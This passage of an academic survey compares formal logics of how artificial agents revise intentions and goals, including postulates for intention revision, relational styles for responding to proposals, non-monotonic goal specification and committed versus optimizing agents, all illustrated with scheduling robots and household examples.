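Van Zee and Doder found two further problems in the theory of Icard and colleagues. Its strong beliefs could include plain predictions, such as that the researcher will have been to The Hague by September. If he also intended to go to New York, his intentions could pass the test for coherence while his weak beliefs contradicted each other. The proof of the representation theorem also used a circular definition that seems to work only for beliefs that don't involve possibility or necessity. The theorem therefore did not cover the beliefs most important to the theory. Icard and Pacuit later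 wrote the 2020 version with van Zee, which corrects these faults.

### Five postulates for intentions

The 2020 theory gives preconditions to sequences of actions as well as to single ones. The researcher satisfies pre(New York) in July and could satisfy pre(The Hague) in August, but he does not satisfy pre(New York, The Hague). Intentions are coherent with an agent's strong beliefs if those beliefs do not rule out a path on which the agent can do all the intended actions in order. Other actions can fill the gaps between them. If the only actions are a and b, and the agent intends a at time 1 and b at time 3, the condition that its beliefs must not rule out is:

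Cohere(I) = ◇₀(pre(a, a, b)₁ ∨ pre(a, b, b)₁)

The agent does not have to believe such a path exists. Van Zee and colleagues prove that if the intentions are coherent, then the weak beliefs are consistent. This implication did not hold under the earlier test.

When an agent with strong beliefs ψ and intentions I receives a new intention i, it revises I to I′ and leaves ψ unchanged.

| Postulate | Condition | In words |
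|---|---|---|
| P1 | (ψ, I′) is coherent. | The agent can carry out its intentions together, as far as it knows. |
| P2 | If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′. | The agent adopts the new intention if it is coherent by itself, whatever it has to give up. |
| P3 | If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′. | If the new intention fits with the old ones, the agent keeps them all. |
| P4 | I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i}. | The agent adopts nothing except the new intention. |
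| P5 | If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent. | The agent drops no intention that it could have kept. |

P1 needs an exception for contradictory beliefs, since no set of intentions, not even the empty set, is coherent with them. P2 resembles the AGM postulate of success in giving priority to the newest intention, and this priority is disputed. P3 and P4 serve the same purpose as the AGM postulates of vacuity and inclusion.

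The first four postulates come from Icard and colleagues. Alone, they would let an agent clear its whole schedule to make room for one appointment. P5 prevents this and resembles a parsimony requirement that Grant and colleagues had proposed. But P5 does not depend on the number or importance of the intentions kept. If Bobby can keep either one long errand or two short ones, either choice satisfies P5, because neither set contains the other.

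A single input can also contain a new belief φ together with the new intention. The agent then revises its beliefs first:

(ψ, I) ∗ (φ, i) = (ψ ∘ φ, I) ⊗ i

The operation ∘ revises the agent's strong beliefs according to the AGM postulates, without considering its intentions. The operation ⊗ then uses the new beliefs to revise the intentions according to P1 to P5. This order prevents wishful thinking. For example, the robot cannot conclude that the lab is open just because it intends to be there. The agent can drop an intention because of a new belief, but adopting an intention can change only its weak beliefs.

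For example, suppose Bobby has money for either food or cleaning equipment, and intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1. It then receives the intention to buy the equipment at time 1. This intention is coherent by itself, so by P2 Bobby adopts it. Bobby must drop the intention to cook because cooking would happen at the same time, and the intention to buy food because that would use up the money. It then intends only to buy the equipment, and no longer weakly believes that it will have food.

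An agent can reach a better result when it receives a new belief and a new intention together than when it receives them one after the other. Suppose it intends to go to the dentist and then eat, and learns that it cannot eat after the dentist. If it also receives the intention to go to the cinema instead of eating, it drops the meal and keeps the dentist. But if it receives the belief first, it must choose between the dentist and the meal. It might keep the meal, then drop that too when it receives the intention to go to the cinema. It would then go only to the cinema, although it could have gone to the dentist first.

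### Actions the agent did not intend

Because any action can fill a gap, intentions may be coherent only because of an action the agent would never want to take. Van Zee and colleagues discuss a case their reviewers raised. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and receives the intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 2. It cannot afford both unless it robs a bank at time 1. If Bobby believes that it could rob one, the two intentions are coherent and P3 requires it to keep both. Bobby then weakly believes that it will rob a bank, although it never intended to.

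They suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will not rob a bank on any possible path, and say that Bobby would then leave out the equipment. However, P2 requires Bobby to adopt the equipment, which it can afford as long as it does not buy food, so it drops the food instead. The suggestion also records a prohibition as a belief about what is possible, which Bobby could later revise. Their other suggestion, to remove robbery from the list of actions, is safer but works only for actions the designer has thought of.

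### What the representation theorem proves

Van Zee and colleagues prove that an operator satisfies the AGM postulates for strong beliefs and P1 to P5 for intentions exactly when rankings and selection functions determine its results. Each set of strong beliefs has a ranking of the possible trees of futures, as in Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem. Each set of intentions has a selection function, which takes the revised beliefs and the new intention and returns the intentions to keep.

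The theorem covers only beliefs and intentions up to some fixed time. Without a time limit, stating everything an agent believes about the future might take an infinitely long formula. If there are finitely many actions and facts, only finitely many different trees exist up to a given time, so a single formula can describe any set of them.

For beliefs, the theorem again derives a ranking from postulates that do not mention one. For intentions, it adds little, because the five conditions on the selection function only restate P1 to P5 with models in place of formulas. It yields no ranking of intentions, and the postulates allow choices that no ranking could produce. Suppose Bobby intends to run errands A, B and C, and learns that it has time for only one. All five postulates allow it to keep A in this case, but to keep B instead if it had also learned that C was impossible, even though A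 would still have been available.

A second theorem covers repeated revision, using Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for the strong beliefs. Van Zee and colleagues also construct an operator that satisfies all these conditions, which shows that they are compatible for consistent inputs. The operator adopts the new intention if it is coherent, then goes through the old ones in the order the agent would carry them out, keeping each one that is coherent with those already kept. If Bobby intends to buy food and then equipment, and learns that it can afford only one of them, the operator keeps the intention to buy food because that comes first. The rule is simple, but it would also keep a trivial errand at noon over an important appointment at three if the two conflicted.

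### The robot under the postulates

In the example of Ana and Ben, the result depends on whether the planner sends Ben's request to the database. The theory assumes that the planner has already decided to adopt any intention it sends.

| Event | Intention for three o'clock if the planner passes on Ben's request | Intention for three o'clock if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the lab | lab | lab |
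| Ben asks for the lobby | lobby | lab |
| The robot reads the notice | lobby | none |
| The door opens | lobby | none |
| Ana cancels | lobby | none |

If the planner passes Ben's request to the robot, P2 requires the robot to adopt it, and the robot drops its intention to be in the lab because it can do only one thing at three. The notice and the open door change the robot's beliefs, but its plan to be in the lobby stays coherent and doesn't change. If the planner ignores Ben, the notice makes the lab intention incoherent, and the robot drops it by P1. When the door opens, the robot correctly revises its belief about the lab, but P4 prevents the old intention from coming back. Unlike Shapiro and Brewka's agent, the robot keeps no record of its past intentions, so the planner has to send the intention again.

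The theory has no operation for cancelling an intention. If Ben had never spoken and Ana cancelled, the robot would still intend to be in the lab. The planner could get around this by sending the intention to do nothing at three, which by P2 would displace the lab intention. But the robot would then be committed to doing nothing, when Ana only wanted to release it from the lab intention.

The postulates only partly solve the scheduling problem that van Zee and colleagues use to motivate their theory. The third version of Bobby intends to shop at two and cook at six. At noon it is ordered to clean for three hours. If each time step is an hour, the order becomes three intentions, to clean at twelve, one and two, and the last displaces the shopping. P5 does not let Bobby drop an intention that is still coherent, so it must keep the intention to cook as long as it might be able to shop at three.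 But P4 prevents the database from adding a shopping trip at three. Unless the planner detects the gap, the household will again have no dinner. Van Zee and colleagues recognise that an agent would need information about its goals to replace an intention instead of discarding it.

### Plans that may fail

So far each action has had a definite result. When results are uncertain, an agent's intentions can pass the coherence test even if they would succeed only by luck. In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024), Motamed, Alechina and colleagues therefore require a minimum chance of success. Intentions are coherent at threshold θ if the agent's beliefs allow a situation in which some policy achieves them with probability greater than θ. A policy specifies what the agent does at each step, depending on what has happened. The designer chooses θ to suit the application.

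Their example is Theo, who has $5 and wants to go to a concert by an obscure band tomorrow. A ticket costs $5. He believes he has at least a 90% chance of getting in if he goes to the ticket office. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1% chance that the venue will send him a free ticket. He then considers buying a $5 beer tomorrow.

| Theo's intention | Best policy | Chance of success | Coherent at θ = 0.05? |
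|---|---|---|---|
| go to the concert | go to the ticket office | at least 0.9 | yes |
| buy a beer | stay at home and keep the money | 1 | yes |
| do both | stay at home and hope for a free ticket | at most 0.01 | no |

Doing both would be coherent with a threshold of 0 but not with 0.05, so if Theo adopts the intention to buy a beer, he has to give up the concert. The threshold also affects his weak beliefs. At 0.05, while he intends to go to the concert, he should expect to have no money left tomorrow, because the definition excludes policies that succeed only by luck, such as getting in on a free ticket. He would not expect this at a threshold of 0, because he might get that ticket.

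Theo then hears that the band has become famous overnight, so the ticket office now gives him at most a 1% chance. Motamed and colleagues conclude that he must give up the concert. This is reasonable, but to derive it from their postulates, one must also assume that he keeps his belief about his chances of getting a free ticket at home. The news contradicts what Theo believed, and the AGM postulates then allow him to discard all his old beliefs and keep only the news. If he did, he would have no opinion about those chances, and going to the concert would still be coherent.

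A threshold for all the intentions together also becomes harder to meet as the agent takes on more of them. Suppose an agent intends to run several independent errands, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all succeed is about 5.2% for 28 errands and 4.7% for 29. If the threshold is 5%, adding the twenty-ninth errand makes the set incoherent, and the agent has to drop one even though each is likely to succeed.

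Intentions in this theory can be more complex than single actions at fixed times. For instance, an agent can intend to keep applying for jobs until it gets one. The postulates for revising intentions have the same form as those for beliefs, with coherence at θ in place of consistency. They yield a ranking of policies together with their sufficiently likely outcomes, so the representation theorem is more informative about intentions than the 2020 theorem. But the ranking may change whenever the strong beliefs do, so an agent could still keep errand A but choose B instead if it had also learned that C was impossible.

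In practice, a designer can specify a ranking by listing progressively weaker versions of each intention. For example, the intention to be in the lab at three with a parcel might weaken to being in the lab at three, and then to no commitment at all. When the agent adopts a new intention, it keeps the strongest version of the old one that is coherent with the new one. An agent that stores only indivisible actions cannot give up part of an intention in this way.

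The theory handles impossible requests worse than the 2020 theory. Its first postulate requires the agent to accept every new intention, even one that is incoherent by itself. If somebody asked Theo to do something he could not achieve, his revised intentions would be incoherent as a whole, and he would lose his plan for the concert. Adopting an achievable intention later would make his intentions coherent again, but it would not restore the concert plan. Motamed and colleagues plan a version that requires acceptance only when the new intention is coherent, as P2 does.

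They prove that a computer can always decide whether beliefs and intentions are coherent, since this amounts to deciding whether a formula of their logic can be true. The memory needed is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10. They do not show that the test requires this much memory, but the bound is too large to guarantee that an agent could run the test every time it receives a request.

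### Intentions of groups

When several agents share a schedule, each may depend on what the others do. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2014), in *Collective Intention Revision from a Database Perspective*, extended the theory of Icard and colleagues to groups, but did so a year before the faults in its axioms were discovered. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, start from a different logic, in which every coalition, including each single agent, can have its own intention.

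They define two kinds of coherence. Intentions are weakly coherent if all the agents could act so that every coalition's intention comes true. They are strongly coherent if each coalition's own part in this joint plan is also enough to achieve its intention, whatever the other agents do.

For example, Alice and Bob have to finish a paper. One must complete a proof, one must write the introduction, and then they need a final discussion before they can submit. In all three cases below, they jointly intend to finish in two steps.

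| Alice intends | Bob intends | Weakly coherent? | Strongly coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| to write the proof | to write the introduction | yes | yes |
| to write the proof | to write the introduction and then hold the discussion | yes | no |
| to write the introduction | to write the introduction | no | no |

In the second case, Bob cannot hold the discussion unless Alice has written the proof, and he cannot make her write it. In the third case, nobody writes the proof, so they cannot finish on time.

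Strong coherence seems too strict in the second case, since Bob relies on Alice only for something she already intends to do. Motamed and colleagues mention an intermediate condition, which Bob's intention would meet: a coalition must be able to achieve its intention if the others act on theirs. However, their representation theorem does not extend to this condition, because the proof relies on properties the condition lacks.

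Conflicts in a group often have several equally good solutions. Suppose two robots each intend to use a charger next, and they receive a joint instruction that exactly one of them should do so. Either robot could give up its intention, and neither choice is better, so the revision returns both solutions as alternatives. The representation theorem allows for this by using rankings that leave some plans uncompared. It shows that, up to a fixed time, an operator satisfies the postulates exactly when it chooses, from the joint plans that fulfil the new intentions, those closest to fulfilling the old ones. Under one operator that Motamed and colleagues construct, the agents keep to their old intentions for as long as possible, giving up the parts furthest in the future first.

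A designer can also rank coalitions by importance, for instance to protect a core team's plans. If the first robot's intention matters more, the revision cannot return only the solution in which the second robot charges, but it can still return both solutions, so the ranking does not always decide which robot charges. The robots then need another way to agree, because if each acts on the solution that favours itself, both will go to the charger.

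## Whether a new command must override existing goals

The success postulate of belief revision, p ∈ B ∗ p, requires an agent to accept whatever it learns. Applied to commands, it would require an agent to adopt whatever someone asks of it and drop any conflicting goal. The two requirements are easy to confuse because a command also conveys information. When Ben asks the robot to be in the lobby at three, the robot can accept that Ben wants it there and still refuse to go. If two reports contradict each other, at least one is false, so an agent that accepts the second has to give up the first. Two conflicting requests, however, may both be reasonable, and Ben's request gives the robot no reason to think that Ana has stopped needing it in the lab.

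The four accounts differ on what the robot should do with his request. Under the 2005 axioms of Shapiro and colleagues, the robot refuses it. Under Khan and Lespérance's theory, the robot stores it at some rank. Under Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's postulates, the outcome depends on the robot's preferences. Van Zee and colleagues require the robot to adopt any request its planner forwards, unless the request is impossible by itself, so their postulate P2 is the success postulate with one exception.

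The best reason for refusing is that other people rely on what the agent has already accepted. If the latest command always took priority, Ana and Ben would both have to keep repeating their requests until three o'clock. A refusal also lets Ben know straight away that he needs to find someone else. But the rule works badly when Ana changes her mind. If she asks for the lobby instead of the lab, the 2005 axioms make the robot refuse her too, because she has not cancelled her first request.

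The argument for ranking requests by importance is that the order in which they arrive has little to do with how much they matter. A robot that always favours the older request, or always favours the newer one, will sometimes put a coffee order ahead of a fire alarm. A ranking avoids this mistake, but someone has to supply it, and a person whose request ranks low may be left waiting without knowing whether the robot will ever come.

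Letting a new command override an old one makes most sense when both come from the same person. Ana makes her second request knowing whatever she has learned since her first. If the first was a mistake, she needs to be able to correct it even when the correction conflicts with the robot's existing goals. This argument does not apply to a command from Ben, who may not even know that Ana has asked for anything.

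### Sixteen responses to a proposal

All these arguments assume that the agent is there to carry out requests, an assumption that De Giacomo and Lespérance question. They note that research on goal change usually deals with an agent that gets an order and adopts it, adapts its own goal to it or, in more recent work on "rebellion", refuses it. They want some agents to respond in as many ways as people do, instead of just obeying or refusing on ethical grounds. They have in mind companions, realistic chatbots, game characters, coaches and programs that help a group of people to talk. They also cite Stuart Russell's warning that an agent should never be fanatically sure of its goals, although that warning supports flexibility in general more than contrariness.

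In De Giacomo and Lespérance's example, Barney and Fred are at home, and Fred lists four things they could do. Fred suggests playing cards or watching a movie, and Barney suggests watching a movie or having tea in the garden, but they end up going out. This would be a little unexpected but not uncommon between two people, and it could be part of the appeal of a companion or a game character. De Giacomo and Lespérance accept that it would seem strange if Fred were a virtual assistant, so their case mostly doesn't apply to the robot in the lab.

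They describe such behaviour with the Elementary Pragmatic Model, which the psychiatrist Piero De Giacomo and Alberto Silvestri developed for family therapy. The model sorts the options by who proposed them, and in the example each of the four regions contains one activity.

| Region | Did Fred propose it? | Did Barney propose it? | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | yes | yes | watch a movie |
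| Maintenance | yes | no | play cards |
| Acceptance | no | yes | have tea |
| Antifunction | no | no | go out |

A relational style specifies, for each of the four regions, whether Fred is open to its activities after the conversation. This gives 2⁴ = 16 styles, numbered F0 to F15. In binary, the digits of a style's number represent the antifunction, acceptance, maintenance and sharing regions, in that order. For example, F5 is 0101, so Fred is open to the acceptance and sharing regions, which together are exactly what Barney proposed.

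The next table shows seven of the styles. Fred's goal before the conversation is ψ₁ and Barney's proposal is ψ₂.

| Style | Code | What Fred is willing to do afterwards | Goal he drops | Goal he adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, sharer | 0001 | movie | none | ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ |
| F3, maintainer | 0011 | movie or cards | none | ψ₁ |
| F5, acceptor of the other's world | 0101 | movie or tea | ψ₁ | ψ₂ |
| F7, acceptor of both worlds | 0111 | movie, cards or tea | ψ₁ | ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ |
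| F8, acceptor of neither world | 1000 | go out | ψ₁ | ¬ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂ |
| F10, "Mary-Mary quite contrary" | 1010 | cards or go out | ψ₁ | ¬ψ₂ |
| F15, total acceptor | 1111 | anything | ψ₁ | a goal that is always true |

Under F3 Fred refuses, and under F5 he obeys. F7 only widens Fred's options. It doesn't commit him to pleasing everybody, since he could satisfy it by playing cards. F8 produces the ending of the story. Under F10, Fred turns against the movie he had suggested, because Barney wants it too.

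### From styles to goals

De Giacomo and Lespérance add the styles to the theory of ranked goals in Khan's thesis. Fred has the goal of doing some activity at level 1 and the goal of a movie or cards at level 2, as a way of achieving it. When he and Barney exchange proposals, the theory changes Fred's goals in four steps:

1. It finds the highest level k at which ψ₁ is one of Fred's prioritized goals.
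2. It drops ψ₁, unless the style is F1, F2 or F3.
3. It finds the most specific parent goal of ψ₁ that is compatible with ψ₂.
4. It adds the goal for the style at level k, as a means to that parent goal.

The parent goal limits how far the conversation can disturb Fred's other plans. With F8 he rejects everything either of them proposed, but he still wants to do something, and going out is the only option left. Khan's version of the theory always puts a new subgoal directly below its parent, so for the fourth step De Giacomo and Lespérance changed it to let the new goal go in at a specified level, here k.

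De Giacomo and Lespérance prove three theorems about the result. First, Fred has the goal in the last column of the table as a prioritized goal at level k, whatever the style. Second, for every style except F1, F2 and F3, he no longer has ψ₁ as a goal at any level other than k, unless ψ₁ has become inevitable. The second theorem excludes level k because the new goal there may imply the old one. For example, if Barney had proposed only the movie and Fred had accepted, Fred would still have the goal of a movie or cards. Third, the new goal is a chosen goal if its parent goal is active and the new goal is compatible with the goals chosen above level k.

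The third theorem distinguishes accepting a goal from acting on it, while the success postulate does not. Even an agent with style F5, which accepts whatever the other person proposes, may store the proposal without acting on it if a more important goal stands in the way. The ranking of the new goal is less satisfactory, because it takes the level of the goal it replaces. If the robot accepts Ben's request in place of Ana's, his request becomes as important as hers was, however trivial it is.

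The sixteen styles also reduce to eight when the two proposals are incompatible. The robot cannot be in the lab and the lobby at once, so the sharing region is empty, and it makes no difference whether a style includes it. A sharer then adopts an impossible goal at level k but keeps its old goal one level down, so it goes to the lab, as a maintainer would.

The formal version of the example has a fault that the diagram doesn't show. Fred's goal is that they eventually watch a movie or play cards, and Barney's is that they eventually watch a movie or have tea. De Giacomo and Lespérance treat the conjunction of these goals as the goal of eventually watching a movie, but Fred and Barney could satisfy both by playing cards today and having tea tomorrow. Negation, in contrast, produces a goal that is too strong, because the negation of "eventually" is "never". With F8, Fred adopts the goal of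 going out and never again watching a movie, playing cards or having tea. The styles work as intended if both proposals concern the same evening and there is time for only one activity.

De Giacomo and Lespérance call their model descriptive, not normative. The theory takes an agent's style as an input and can be used to derive what follows from it, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one style over another. They leave the question of how an agent should select a style for a situation to future work.

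### How often people use each style

That choice could be based on human behaviour. De Giacomo and Lespérance say experiments have shown that people use all sixteen styles, mostly F3 and F1, and that the pattern is similar for all "normal" individuals. They suggest that perhaps artificial agents should mix their styles in similar proportions.

The experiments use a test that comes from psychiatry. De Giacomo, L’Abate and colleagues, in *The Elementary Pragmatic Model* (2012), describe a version with 90 short sentences, such as "Many paths lead to doubt" and "Some things can't change". It has three stages and takes about 40 minutes:

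1. Participants see each sentence for a few seconds and mark the ones that interest or affect them most.
2. They see 40 of the sentences again, picked at random, as an example of other choices that exist.
3. They see all 90 again and make a fresh selection.

The test yields four scores, one for each region. The acceptance score, for example, is the proportion of sentences that a participant chose in the third stage, out of those they passed over in the first and then saw in the second. The researchers compared 124 undergraduates with 32 patients diagnosed with depression, 52 with schizophrenia and 25 with eating disorders. The patients with schizophrenia differed significantly from the students on all four scores, those with depression on two and those with eating disorders on one. De Giacomo and Lespérance cite *Sentences with Strong Psychological Impact in Psychotherapy* (Margari and De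 Giacomo, 2008), which also reports significant differences between clinical and non-clinical participants.

The test therefore seems to pick up some difference between the groups, but it does not measure how often anyone uses each style, because it gives only four numbers and there are sixteen frequencies to find. A participant who scores one half in every region could be using F0 (rejecting everything) half the time and F15 (accepting everything) the other half. An even mix of F3 and F12, of F5 and F10, or of all sixteen styles would give the same scores. A mix of at most five styles can reproduce any four scores, so no result of this test could show that people use all sixteen.

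De Giacomo, L'Abate and colleagues acknowledge in *Diagnostic and therapeutic potential of the Elementary Pragmatic Model* (2013) that the scores do not determine the sixteen weights without further assumptions. They also describe the same results with only three styles, F0, F3 and F15. In both descriptions, F3 prevails in people without a psychiatric disorder. That finding is more believable than the rest of the profile because it mostly reflects people's tendency to repeat their earlier choices.

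We could learn little about rational goal change even from exact frequencies. The participants were choosing sentences they liked, nobody had asked them to do anything or was relying on them, and the "other person" was a random selection. The results also depended on the material, since participants maintained and shared more with statements than with questions. Such frequencies could help a designer make a game character believable, but they could not be used to decide whether the robot should refuse Ben. A robot that picked its style at random would sometimes abandon Ana for no reason anyone could give her. De Giacomo and Lespérance point out that nobody has studied how often people switch from one style to another. Knowing what makes them switch would be even more useful, for example whether they accept more from an employer than from a stranger.

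### Amending an instruction without replacing it

In everyday life a new command is often a correction to an earlier one, and then the agent should neither refuse it nor let it replace the old goal. Chitta Baral and Jicheng Zhao designed two logics for such corrections. They start from linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe endless paths and where an added requirement can only narrow the set of acceptable paths. If someone has told an agent to bring coffee, adding "or tea, if the machine is broken" does not release it from bringing coffee. The speaker has to withdraw the first formula and write another. Their *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* (2007) allows later rules to make exceptions, so an agent told to keep p true at all times can later be told that p need not be true under certain conditions.

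The first logic had a drawback. The speaker had to declare in advance whether exceptions to a rule would be weak or strong. A weak exception lifts a requirement ("if the machine is broken, don't worry about the coffee"), while a strong one reverses it ("if the machine is broken, don't bring coffee"). Baral and Zhao (2008), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, remove this restriction with rules of the form:

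⟨h : [r](f₁ ⇝ f₂)⟩

The rule means that normally, if f₁ is true, f₂ should be too. Exceptions to the rule can be attached to its label, r, and h is the label of the rule to which this one is an exception. For an initial goal, h is the special label g.

Their example concerns John, who has an agent that runs errands in his office. He first asks it to bring him coffee:

⟨g : [r₀](⊤ ⇝ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇back))⟩

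The agent must at some point get coffee and after that come back. Then John remembers that the coffee machine was broken the day before, and adds that tea will do if it still is:

⟨r₀ : [r₁](⊤ ⇝ ◇([r₂](⊤ ⇝ coffee) ∧ ◇back))⟩
⟨r₂ : [r₃](broken ⇝ tea)⟩

The first of these rules repeats the errand but gives the coffee its own label, r₂. The second is an exception to r₂. To work out what the agent must now do, the logic limits each rule to the cases that none of its exceptions cover, and adds the exceptions beside it. The requirement for coffee becomes:

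(¬broken ⇒ coffee) ∧ (broken ⇒ tea)

A colleague then calls to say that he has ordered a new machine, so John makes an exception to the exception:

⟨r₃ : [r₄](newMachine ⇝ coffee)⟩

Finally he remembers how he likes his tea, and adds one more rule. The agent's errand changes as follows.

| John's latest instruction | What the agent must bring |
|---|---|
| Bring coffee. | coffee |
| Tea is fine if the machine is broken. | tea if the machine is broken, otherwise coffee |
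| If the new machine is there, bring coffee. | tea if the old machine is broken and there is no new one, otherwise coffee |
| If you bring tea, set the tea machine to "very hot" first and bring extra sugar. | the same, but with the hot setting just before the tea, and sugar |

John never withdraws an instruction, which suits someone in a hurry or directing a rescue robot as reports come in. But his second instruction had to restate the whole errand because he had not given the coffee its own label at the start. The method saves the most work for speakers who can guess which part they will want to change. The final goal would also let an agent break the coffee machine and bring tea if tea was easier, which John would not like.

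Which command prevails depends on how the commands are labeled. If Ben's request is labeled as another initial goal, the logic combines it with Ana's, and the robot has to be in the lab and the lobby at the same time. If it is labeled as an exception to Ana's rule, the robot goes to the lobby. The time of the request makes no difference because the rules form an unordered set.

Withdrawing an exception is harder than making one. If Ben cancels by adding a rule that his request no longer applies, the logic lifts the requirement to be in the lobby but does not restore the one to be in the lab. Somebody would have to restate Ana's request, just as John had to repeat the word "coffee" when he mentioned the new machine. A record of separate requests handles this case better.

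### Whether authority belongs in the theory

Whether a new command should override an existing goal depends on who may attach an exception to whose rule, which Baral and Zhao do not specify. In the earlier example, a robot that already has the goal of being in the lab is asked to be in the lobby at three. If the request comes from Ana, who has changed her mind, the robot should go to the lobby. If it comes from Ben, who knows nothing of Ana's plans, the robot should probably keep its goal of being in the lab. The robot's goals and the content of the request are the same in both cases, so a rule that considers only these must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one of them. This counts against any unconditional postulate, whether it requires the agent to obey or to refuse.

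A conditional postulate could still hold in both cases. It might require the agent to adopt a request it can fulfil if the requester has authority over enough of the conflicting goals to make room for it. If everyone had authority over every goal, this would amount to P2. If nobody had authority over any goal, an agent that refused every request the postulate did not require it to adopt would behave as in the 2005 account, adopting only requests that conflicted with no existing goal. To apply the postulate, the agent would have to remember who requested each goal, but the 2007 record of requests does not store this.

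Authority may not need a separate place in the logic. In a simple chain of command, a designer could rank requests by the requester's position, and rank requests from the same person from newest to oldest. The existing theories of ranked goals would then be enough. But authority often depends on the subject. Ana may overrule Ben about the laboratory, Ben may overrule a receptionist about visitors, and the receptionist may overrule Ana about the fire doors. If their three requests conflict, no single ranking can respect all three relations, and under the conditional postulate the requests could keep displacing one another for as long as the three people repeated them. A representation theorem for agents that know who made each request would show which patterns of authority reduce to a ranking. The theorems for beliefs and intentions do not cover this, because none of them includes the requester.

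## Whether to stay with a chosen goal when a better one becomes possible

Even without a new command, an agent may become able to pursue a goal that it ranks above its current one but could not pursue before. An optimizing agent switches to the higher goal at once, while a committed agent keeps its current goal until it achieves it, finds it impossible or decides to drop it.

The case for switching is that the agent had fewer options when it chose its current goal. If it were choosing now, its own ranking would favour the new goal, and having started on the current one does not make that goal more important. An agent that never switches misses every better goal that becomes possible later and conflicts with its current one.

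The case for staying is that reconsidering and switching have drawbacks that the ranking leaves out. Deliberation takes time, and the world may change in the meantime, which is partly why Bratman thought that agents with limited resources need intentions. Switching also wastes work already done towards the old goal. Suppose the lab and the lobby are ten minutes apart, and every five minutes the robot hears a report about the lab door that contradicts the last one. If it always pursues the highest-ranked goal it believes possible, it will keep turning round in the corridor and reach neither room.

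Some switches between goals bring no benefit. Khan points out that in Shapiro and Brewka's theory two goals can tie, and the agent may settle the same tie differently after each event. If the lab and the lobby were tied, the robot could abandon one for the other after an irrelevant event, such as somebody turning on a light. Khan avoids this by ranking all goals in a single order without ties. A designer could also settle ties in favour of the goal the agent is already pursuing.

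### Two agents from one store of goals

Khan's thesis starts with the optimizing agent described earlier, which stores a set of paths for each priority level and chooses afresh after every event. Four changes turn it into a committed agent:

- At the start, every path at every level must begin in a situation that the agent thinks possible.
- At the start, at least one path must satisfy all the levels together: ∃p ∀n G(p, n, s).
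- The agent can adopt a goal only if the goal is compatible with everything it has already chosen, including lower-ranked goals. It cannot drop a goal that it knows to be inevitable.
- After each event, the agent works down the list and deletes any goal that has become impossible or no longer fits with the goals above it.

The last change matters most because it leaves only chosen goals on the committed agent's list. When a goal is blocked, the optimizing agent keeps it and marks it as inactive, whereas the committed agent replaces it with a trivial goal. The committed agent's list can therefore no longer hold desires in the usual sense, since those may conflict or be impossible.

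To see how the two agents differ, suppose Ana has asked the robot to be in the lab at three, and Cara has asked it to water the lab plants at four. Ben then asks it to stay in the lobby from three until five, which conflicts with both requests. Ana's request ranks highest, then Ben's, then Cara's.

| Event | Optimizing robot | Committed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cara make their requests | chooses the lab and the plants | chooses the lab and the plants |
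| Ben asks for the lobby | stores his request as inactive | cannot adopt his request |
| The robot learns that the lab is locked until half past three | chooses the lobby and gives up the plants for now | deletes the lab goal and keeps the plants |
| Ben cancels at half past three | chooses the plants again | still has the plants |

The committed robot is idle from three until half past, and nobody is in the lobby, even though Ben's request outranks Cara's. But Cara can rely on the committed robot throughout, while the optimizing robot waters her plants only because Ben happens to change his mind.

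If Ben asked again after the news about the lock, the committed robot still could not adopt his request, because it conflicts with watering the plants. A request to help evacuate the building would fail in the same way. Khan notes that the agent can drop the lower goals and then adopt the new one, but the theory has no rule for when it should do so.

Deleting blocked goals also has a drawback unrelated to switching. Suppose the robot has two errands, learns that its battery will last for only one, and deletes the less important errand. If the remaining errand then turns out to be impossible, the robot has nothing left to do, even though it could still run the errand it deleted. An agent could avoid this by storing blocked goals and reactivating them only when they would not displace anything it had chosen. In the example with Ben, such a robot would keep its promise to Cara, but go to the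 lobby if she cancelled. Khan leaves a hybrid of the two strategies for future work.

### Which goals persist

In the optimizing theory, stored goals are stable, but the agent can change which ones it chooses. Khan and Lespérance prove that if an agent has a stored goal that something eventually be true, and knows that it is not true yet, the agent keeps that goal after any action other than dropping a goal. Whether the goal stays chosen depends on the goals with higher priority.

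For the committed agent, Khan proves that a goal of this kind stays both stored and chosen after an action if:

- the agent knows that it has not yet achieved the goal;
- the action is possible and does not drop a goal;
- the agent does not intend that the action not happen next;
- the action gives the agent no information beyond the fact that it has happened.

None of the theorem's conditions concerns higher goals becoming possible, which is the point of commitment. But the last two conditions exclude most surprises. The theorem does not cover the news about the lock, because that gives the robot information, or a bankruptcy that the agent intends to avoid. In the table, the rule for updating the list preserves Cara's goal after the news because the robot can still water the plants and no higher goal prevents it.

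After each event, the committed agent has to test whether every goal on its list is still possible and still fits with the goals above it, much as the optimizing agent does. Commitment mainly saves the agent the work of replacing plans that were still good.

### SR-APL

Khan builds a programming language on the committed agent, called SR-APL (Simple Rational Agent Programming Language). The programmer supplies a theory of the agent's actions, knowledge and goals, together with a library of rules of this form:

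φ : Ψ ← σ

The rule means that if the agent has the goal φ and knows that Ψ is true, it should consider adopting the plan σ. Other agent languages have similar rules.

Khan uses an example to show why an agent should check a new plan against its other intentions. An agent has four blocks, coloured blue, yellow, green and red, which it can stack but not unstack. It wants one tower with the green block on any block but the yellow one, and another with the blue block on any block but the red one. Its plan library allows it to put green on blue for the first tower and blue on green for the second. If it adopts both plans and starts by putting blue on green, it can never build the first tower.

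An SR-APL agent adopts a plan only if, as far as it knows, some course of action would both carry out the plan and fulfil its other intentions. In this example, that means putting green on red and blue on yellow. Khan proves that, without outside interference, every run of this program ends with both towers built.

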